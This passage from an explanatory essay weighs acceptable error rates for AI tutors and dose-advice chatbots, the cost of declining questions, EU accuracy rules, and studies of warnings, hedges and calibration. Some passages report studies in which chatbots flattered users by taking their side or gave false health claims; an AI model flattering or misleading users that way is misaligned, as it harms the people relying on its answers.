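At an error rate of 1%, the school's tutor would be well over its limit. The limit for drug doses is 1,000 times stricter than the tutor's, but the acceptable error rate is only ten times lower, mainly because people rarely ask about doses. For a carer who asked about them every day, the error rate would have to be another 70 times lower to give the same protection.

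The number of false beliefs held at once is also a poor measure of harm from wrong doses, because someone may take a wrong dose the same day they form the belief. A million users would ask 100,000 questions a week, get 29 wrong answers and believe 25 of them. They would hold only about 100 false beliefs at a time but form about 1,300 a year. It makes more sense to limit the number of new false beliefs about doses. A limit of ten a year for the million users would allow about one wrong answer in 440,000.

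These budgets are only as accurate as the estimates behind them. Across the inputs tried earlier for the school, the highest error rate that would leave no more than 100 false beliefs at the end of the year ranges from 0.02% to 10%. A school can therefore use the formula to compare services, but it can't rely on the exact figure.

### The case against strict budgets

A system can meet almost any limit on errors by declining more questions, but it then withholds more right answers too. Suppose novices ask a chatbot 1,000 questions. On 900 of them it has a 99.9% chance of being right, and on the other 100 it has a 95% chance. If it answers only when its chance of being right is at least 90%, it answers everything and gets about six wrong. If the threshold is 98.7%, it declines the 100 harder questions and gets about one wrong, avoiding about five wrong answers but withholding about 95 right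 ones.

If a chatbot withholds 100 answers, 95 of them right and five wrong, and a wrong answer does 76.5 times as much harm as a right one does good, withholding them is better overall, provided that the people who asked go without an answer. But many will look elsewhere. If everyone turns to a source that is right 90% of the time, they get ten wrong answers instead of five. If half of them do that and the rest give up, they get five wrong answers, as many as the chatbot would have given, and 50 fewer right ones.

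When an AI system declines a question, let *w* be the share of people who look elsewhere and *p*₀ the error rate of the source they find. Declining reduces the number of wrong answers only if *w* × *p*₀ is lower than the system's own chance of being wrong. The other source's mistakes might be easier to notice, for example because two web pages contradict each other, which would favour declining. But going without an answer can also be harmful, as when someone needs to know at once whether two medicines are safe together.

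To apply this, a developer would need to know how often teachers, textbooks and ordinary web searches are wrong, and no one seems to have measured that per answer. The closest evidence comes from unusual material. Most of the statistics teachers in Haller and Krauss's study accepted a false statement about significance tests, but the researchers had chosen statements that express common mistakes. About 3% of SimpleQA's answer key is faulty, although its makers tried to make it accurate. In the UK trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, auditors found factual errors in 0.14% of the AI's messages. An AI tutor could well be more accurate on school mathematics than many of the sources a pupil would otherwise use, but confirming this would require testing both on the same questions.

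### What students gain from an AI tutor

An error budget can also be so strict that a school can't use the tutor at all. How much its students then lose depends on how much they would have learned from it, and two randomised trials from 2026 had very different results on this.

The more favourable result came from a study of 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone (Google and Fab AI, 2026, *Teaching with Gemini*). Half of the classrooms continued as usual. In the others, teachers received five to six hours of training and were asked to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. Their students' maths scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than the other students' scores, which Google DeepMind (2026) equates with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. This result already includes any effect of Gemini's wrong answers that the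 test could detect. A school that had rejected the tutor for making mistakes would have given up that gain.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found much smaller gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Over two years, they tested Khan Academy's practice exercises with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which was set to coach students without giving them the answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as students gain from Khan Academy without AI. One reason may be that the students seldom used the tutor, in which case they also got few wrong answers from it.

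A tutor can hold students back even when its answers are right. In the Turkish trial of ChatGPT, the researchers mainly blamed students copying its answers, which a lower error rate won't prevent.

The acceptable error rate therefore depends on how much the tutor helps. Suppose each student learns and keeps one true thing a week that they would not have learned otherwise. At an error rate of 1%, each student at the school forms 0.085 false beliefs a week, or about one for every 12 true ones. The tutor is then worth having if one false belief does less harm than 12 true ones do good. If students would have learned just as much from exercises without AI, even a very low error rate is hard to justify by learning alone.

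### Showing that an error rate is low enough

A developer who has settled on a budget still has to show that the system meets it. Suppose the developer checks a random sample of *n* answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate for which that chance is below 5%. The limit is where

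(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, and for small error rates ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If a test of 300 answers finds no errors, the error rate is therefore probably below 1%. If a test of 3,000 finds none, the rate is probably below 0.1%. Showing that the tutor meets its limit of 0.29% would take about 1,000 answers without an error, and showing that the dose service meets its limit of one error in 440,000 would take 1.3 million.

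A good enough system can easily fail this test. A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, has only a 22% chance of giving 3,000 answers without a mistake. A larger sample that allows a few errors is fairer. With 10,000 answers, the developer can allow up to four errors and keep the same 95% guarantee, and the system's chance of passing doubles to 44%.

The same statistics apply when a check finds errors. The UK trial found five errors in 3,617 messages, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.29%, which is at the edge of the school tutor's error budget. If the auditors missed two more errors, the upper limit would be 0.36%, which is over that budget.

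A sample of everyday questions can also miss a high error rate on a rare subject. If one question in 100 is about a drug dose, 3,000 answers include only about 30 on doses. Even if all 30 are right, the error rate on doses could be nearly 10%. The developer would have to sample dose questions separately, and do so again whenever a new version of the model might behave differently.

### What the law requires

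The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes a direct duty of accuracy only on systems it classes as high-risk. These must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". According to *Article 15*, a European Commission page summarising the duty, the instructions for use must state that level and how the developer measured it.

The Act doesn't set an acceptable error rate. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that no single number could work, because accuracy is meaningful only after someone decides which errors matter most. They cite a skin-cancer app that claimed 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that a system that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well across the whole population.

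A developer who compares a system with people must still choose between the average person and the best one as the standard. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think the right standard depends on what the system replaces. If it takes over check-ups from dermatologists, it should do better than they do, but if it only adds to visits to a family doctor, a lower standard may be enough. European standards bodies are drafting a technical standard on accuracy, which the researchers expect to deal mostly with procedure and let developers choose the threshold.

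The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes some in education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Most systems already on sale by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

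The education entry on the list covers AI that evaluates what students have learned, so it could include a tutor that marks work but probably not one that only answers questions. These rules would set no accuracy requirement for a general-purpose chatbot that gives a student the wrong definition of an ordinal variable.

A company may still have to pay for a chatbot's mistake under ordinary law. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because the chatbot on its website had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Another page of the site had the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why the passenger should have known which to believe. He could show what the error had cost him because he had paid the higher fare. It would be much harder for a student to show a loss from an hour of confusion about Spearman's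 coefficient.

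## How to signal doubt to people who cannot check

A system that is unsure of an answer can give it with a warning instead of declining to answer. Most chatbots already carry a general notice that they can make mistakes, and researchers have also tested hedged wording, confidence scores, and links and buttons for checking. An expert who sees a warning might find the mistake by looking at the answer again, but a beginner can do the same and still see nothing wrong.

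### What a beginner can do with a warning

Suppose the tutor had added "I'm not sure about this" to its wrong definition of an ordinal variable. The sociology student still couldn't have worked out the right definition. They could only have withheld belief, asked somebody, or looked the term up. It would have been more useful for the tutor to say what was in doubt and where the student could check it, for example: "I may have confused ordinal with nominal variables. Both definitions are in chapter 2 of your textbook."

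*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) shows that a warning achieves little without such a source. The 301 participants read AI models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated how likely each was to be right. For the exam questions, they also chose an answer themselves. In some versions, the model's explanation began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure".

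The researchers then looked only at cases where this wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate. Across all the exam questions, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. They had only their own knowledge and the model's response to go on, so knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find a better one.

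### How often a warning would be right

Suppose a system puts a flag on doubtful answers. The flag catches 80% of wrong answers but also appears on 5% of right ones. At an error rate of 1%, 10,000 answers include 100 wrong ones. The flag appears on 80 of those and on 495 of the 9,900 right answers, so only 80 of the 575 flags, or 14%, are correct. In general, if *p* is the error rate, *s* the share of wrong answers flagged and *f* the share of right answers flagged, the share of flags that are correct is

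*p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

| Error rate | Flags that are correct | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.02% |

The same flag therefore becomes less reliable as the system becomes more accurate. At an error rate of 1%, half of the flags would be correct only if the system flagged no more than about 0.8% of its right answers.

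A flag can be worth acting on even if most flagged answers are correct. If a wrong definition confuses a student for an hour, a one-minute check prevents about eight minutes of confusion on average when the answer is flagged, compared with about eight seconds when it isn't. The flag gives beginners a way to decide what to check, which they otherwise lack.

But students may not keep checking for long. A student who asks 20 questions a week would see about one flag a week, and only one flag in seven would be correct. After several false alarms in a row, many students would probably start ignoring the flags, and then they would not find out when one was correct.

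### What people conclude when there is no flag

Flagging some answers can also change how people judge the rest. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found this with news headlines. In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans judged 24 headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw a "disputed" label on half of the false ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the label lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187, while the rating for unlabelled false headlines rose slightly, to 0.229. Of the participants who were asked about the unlabelled headlines, about a fifth thought that fact-checkers had verified them.

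The effect was larger in a second experiment, with 1,568 social media users and a bold red "FALSE" stamp. People who saw no stamps were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. People who saw the stamp on three quarters of the false headlines were willing to share 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the unstamped ones. The effect disappeared when the researchers also stamped "TRUE" on most of the true headlines, because a missing stamp then clearly meant that nobody had checked the headline.

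Pennycook and colleagues show with a mathematical model that it is reasonable to trust an unlabelled headline somewhat more if fact-checkers have labelled some of the false ones. The same applies to a chatbot's unflagged answers. In the example, 0.2% of them are wrong, compared with 1% of all answers, so users would be right to trust them more. But they would also trust the 20 wrong answers that the flag missed.

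The flag does more good than harm only if enough people act on it. If students notice 15% of errors and believe half of the rest, as in the school example, 100 wrong answers without flags lead to about 43 false beliefs. Suppose that 80 of those errors are now flagged and that students believe all 20 unflagged ones. If they reject every flagged error, they form only those 20 false beliefs. If they ignore the flags, they form another 34, for a total of 54. The flags would have to prevent about a third of those 34 for students to be no worse off than without them.

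### Notices that never change

A permanent notice under the chat box avoids this problem because it applies to every answer, but it doesn't help anyone decide which answer to doubt. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of disclaimers, raises the further concerns that people who see the same notice repeatedly may stop paying attention to it, and that others may take it as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

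*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested permanent banners on 2,610 people. Each discussed a real conflict in their life with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but they were still about as convinced as other participants that they had been in the right.

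Flattery may be harder to resist than a wrong definition, because people want to believe it. Ibrahim and colleagues raise the possibility that notices about factual mistakes fail in the same way, but they don't claim it. If these notices do fail, a student could agree that chatbots make mistakes and still copy down the wrong definition.

Labeling a chatbot as an AI may do little because most people already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of the people who saw no label knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of them wrongly remembered seeing a label. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its influence, although fewer people remembered this notice than the plain AI label (79% compared with 98%). Many users presumably also know that chatbots make mistakes, so a notice saying so may also have little effect.

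Li and colleagues tested a more forceful version on people learning a technical subject, with a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every reply. The learners adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. The researchers concluded that such a signal has to be more credible, and that learners who turn away from the chatbot need some other reason to keep working. A hedge on every reply doesn't help learners tell which answers to doubt. At an error rate of 1%, a student who discarded answers at random would discard 99 right ones for every wrong one, on average.

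### Hedging some answers and not others

The wording of a hedge affects how people respond to it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% when it began "I would answer it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". Two phrases that mean much the same, "I'm pretty sure it's" and "I'm fairly sure it's", scored 52% and 68%, but that gap could be due to chance, because the percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase.

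The gap between 4% and 96% is far too large for that. If students reacted to a flag the way these people reacted to "I'm not sure", they would reject nearly every flagged answer, even though 86% of those answers are right.

Hedging can help when a system is often wrong. In an experiment published in 2024, about 400 people answered medical questions that most laypeople couldn't answer from memory. With help from an AI that was wrong half the time, people got 64% right. When the AI began half of its answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", they got 73% right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's unclear, but" had a weaker effect. A group with no AI, nearly all of whom searched the web, got 74% right.

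The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges gave no information about which ones were wrong. They may have worked just by making people more careful. With the first-person phrases, hedging an answer raised people's accuracy from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong, and lowered it from 92% to 89% when the AI was right. If these differences are real, random hedging helps only when more than about a quarter of the AI's answers are wrong. At an error rate of 1%, hedging 10,000 answers this way would cause about 300 mistakes and prevent about eight.

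In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) used similar questions to test more detailed signals. Their 192 participants had degrees but did not work in medicine, so most were probably novices on these questions. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and others saw uncertain words highlighted in red. A control group saw the same answers without these signals.

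None of the signals made people more accurate: they got 62% to 65% of the questions right with a signal and 66% without. People who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI more often than the control group (73% compared with 67%). Those who saw a score for each step checked less, opening a link for 32% of the questions compared with 56% in the control group, and doing fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores seemed to give people enough information to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. The model was often confident when it was wrong, so better scores might have helped more.

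Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guide for designers, suggests phrases such as "I am 60% confident that". It warns that measures to reduce overreliance on AI can backfire, and advises designers to test them with the system's users.

Some warnings state a condition that a beginner can check alone. Full Fact, which scored chatbots partly on whether they communicate uncertainty, found that some answers about rules that differ across the UK lacked such warnings. A reader in Scotland who knows nothing about the law still knows where they live, so "this is the rule in England" is much more useful to them than "I'm not sure".

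### Shorter and plainer answers

A developer could also remove some unjustified trust, without having to know which answers are wrong, by cutting all explanations from around 100 words to around 30. Steyvers and colleagues found that people had more confidence in longer explanations, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, learners with a less wordy chatbot were better at catching errors that involved a logical fallacy, but they didn't consult other sources more often. A shorter answer may make a faulty argument easier to see. The wrong definition of an ordinal variable contains no argument, so the student would probably have missed it in a shorter answer too.

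In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people put a question to an AI health assistant that gave them false information. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Some of the claims were absurd, including one that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

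Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found something similar with 199 people and six factual questions. Half used a neutral chatbot and half used a warm one, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often. A plainer tutor might therefore leave pupils with fewer false beliefs, but if they enjoyed it less, they might also use it less and learn less from it.

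### Links and buttons for checking

Liao and Sundar also tested ways to prompt people to check. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a verification button to continue, and some could choose whether to click it. A fourth group had none of these. Nearly half of those with a choice checked the information. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, not among those who only saw the icon.

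People who choose to click may already be more sceptical, but that can't explain the result for people who were required to click. A larger limitation is that the assistant gave everyone false information in response to a single prompt. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would keep using a button that confirmed the answer 99 times in 100, though research on rare errors suggests that many would stop.

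Yazan and colleagues tested people in conditions closer to ordinary use. Their chatbot was right half the time. Participants could click a button to search the web or consult any other source, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some people checked every answer and others never checked. Whether people checked depended more on how much they already trusted chatbots than on the answer itself.

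The chatbot's own links made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that people opened. Even when someone follows a link, the page may not support the answer, as often happened with Google's AI Overviews.

People who consulted another AI were more accurate, while those who searched the web were not. This may be partly because the researchers chose the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer to each question, so anyone who searched was likely to find the same mistake again. A search for "ordinal variable" would have helped the sociology student much more, because nearly every page on the subject defines it correctly.

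### Whether models know when they are wrong

A system can flag its doubtful answers only if it can identify them. The usual test is *calibration*, the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated system is right on 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence. Researchers often summarise calibration as the *expected calibration error*. They group answers by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

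A useful flag needs *discrimination* as well as good calibration, meaning that the system has lower confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A system that is right 99% of the time and states 99% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% if the scores were random.

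The three models that Steyvers and colleagues tested scored 75% to 78% on this measure. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% to 60%, so the models had useful information about their own reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

Even 78% discrimination is too low for the flag in the example. If confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a system with 78% discrimination that flags 5% of its right answers will catch only about 29% of its wrong ones. At an error rate of 1%, about one in 18 flagged answers would be wrong. To catch 80% of wrong answers while still flagging 5% of right ones, the system would need discrimination of about 96%. The models tested are now old, and the researchers chose questions with a wide spread of confidence, so the figures may differ for current models and ordinary questions.

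The confidence that a model states in words can be a poor guide. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites 2023 research in which models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were. It also cites a 2025 finding that models explained probabilities less often when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious, which may be when a beginner most needs that explanation.

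More recently, Kalai and colleagues used a consistency check that asked each question twice. The published scores for Gemini 3 Pro imply that flagging disagreements between the two answers would have caught about two thirds of its wrong answers, but also flagged one in seven of its right ones. If these rates held but the model got only 1% of answers wrong, only about 5% of the flagged answers would be wrong. The model would probably contradict itself less often on easier questions, so there should be fewer false alarms.

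Some newer models, such as Gemini 4 Carbon, seem much better at recognising what they don't know. But their hallucination rates may be low partly because they are reluctant to guess.

About a third of Gemini 3 Pro's errors passed the consistency check because the model gave the same wrong answer twice. A signal based on a model's uncertainty cannot flag an error when the model shows no uncertainty. Errors shared across users are especially likely to pass, since the model gives everyone the same wrong answer. Such a flag would therefore catch mostly random errors. It could also make the shared errors more convincing, because people tend to trust unflagged answers more when others are flagged (the implied truth effect).

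### Checks that don't rely on the student

The simplest alternative is for the system to withhold every answer it would have flagged. In the example, this blocks 80 wrong answers and 495 right ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about six times as much harm as a right one does good. This is the answer threshold rule applied to answers with an 86% chance of being right. A flag with a page reference seems better for a definition that a student can look up in a minute, but withholding the answer may be safer for a drug dose that nobody is available to confirm. Kalai and colleagues tested abstention on models but not its effect on learners.

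A second AI system could check each answer before the student sees it and flag any it disagrees with. Suppose each system is wrong 1% of the time, and the second makes the same mistake in 30% of the cases where the first is wrong. Among 10,000 answers from the first system, the second would flag about 70 of the 100 wrong ones. It would also flag about 70 right ones, because its own answers to those questions are wrong. Half of the flags would be correct, compared with 14% in the earlier example, but the 30 shared errors would reach the student unflagged.

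The 30% is an assumption, and the agreement between models that Kim, Garg and colleagues found suggests that the true figure could be higher.

The second system would do better with a reliable source to check against. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* recommends giving chatbots a curated database of evidence, though it notes that a general one would have to cover many topics and stay up to date. This is much easier for a course, because the textbook already covers most of what students will ask and changes slowly. A checker that compared the tutor's definition with the textbook's would have a good chance of catching the confusion about ordinal variables, even if both systems had learned the same mistake.

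A teacher could also review the flagged answers. At 30 seconds each, this would take less than ten hours a week, compared with 167 hours for all 20,000 of the school tutor's weekly answers. A teacher who recognised every error among the flagged answers would catch 160 of the week's 200 errors. False alarms matter less here because the teacher can settle most of them quickly and the students never see them. Flagging also raises the share of errors among the answers under review from 1% to 14%, and people miss fewer errors when errors are more common.

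Teachers make mistakes too, as Haller and Krauss found, and a teacher who shares a misconception with the AI tutor will approve its answer. Human supervision has at least been tried with pupils, in UK classrooms where human tutors oversaw LearnLM's draft messages, but the trial didn't measure how many false beliefs the supervision prevented.

Schools could also keep students away from chatbots until they have learned the basics of a subject. The evidence that this would help is indirect. Li and colleagues' earlier study and Steinbach and colleagues' trial both suggest that prior knowledge partly protects learners from errors. If a few weeks of ordinary teaching raised the share of errors students catch from 15% to 50%, the same number of wrong answers would create 41% fewer false beliefs.

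But students would lose the tutor's help when they may need it most. No published trial seems to have compared students who start using a chatbot at different points in a course. A school could instead delay the tutor topic by topic, so that a lesson or textbook introduces the definitions and the tutor helps with exercises afterwards. The sociology student would then have seen the right definition of an ordinal variable first, and the tutor's version would have contradicted something they already knew.
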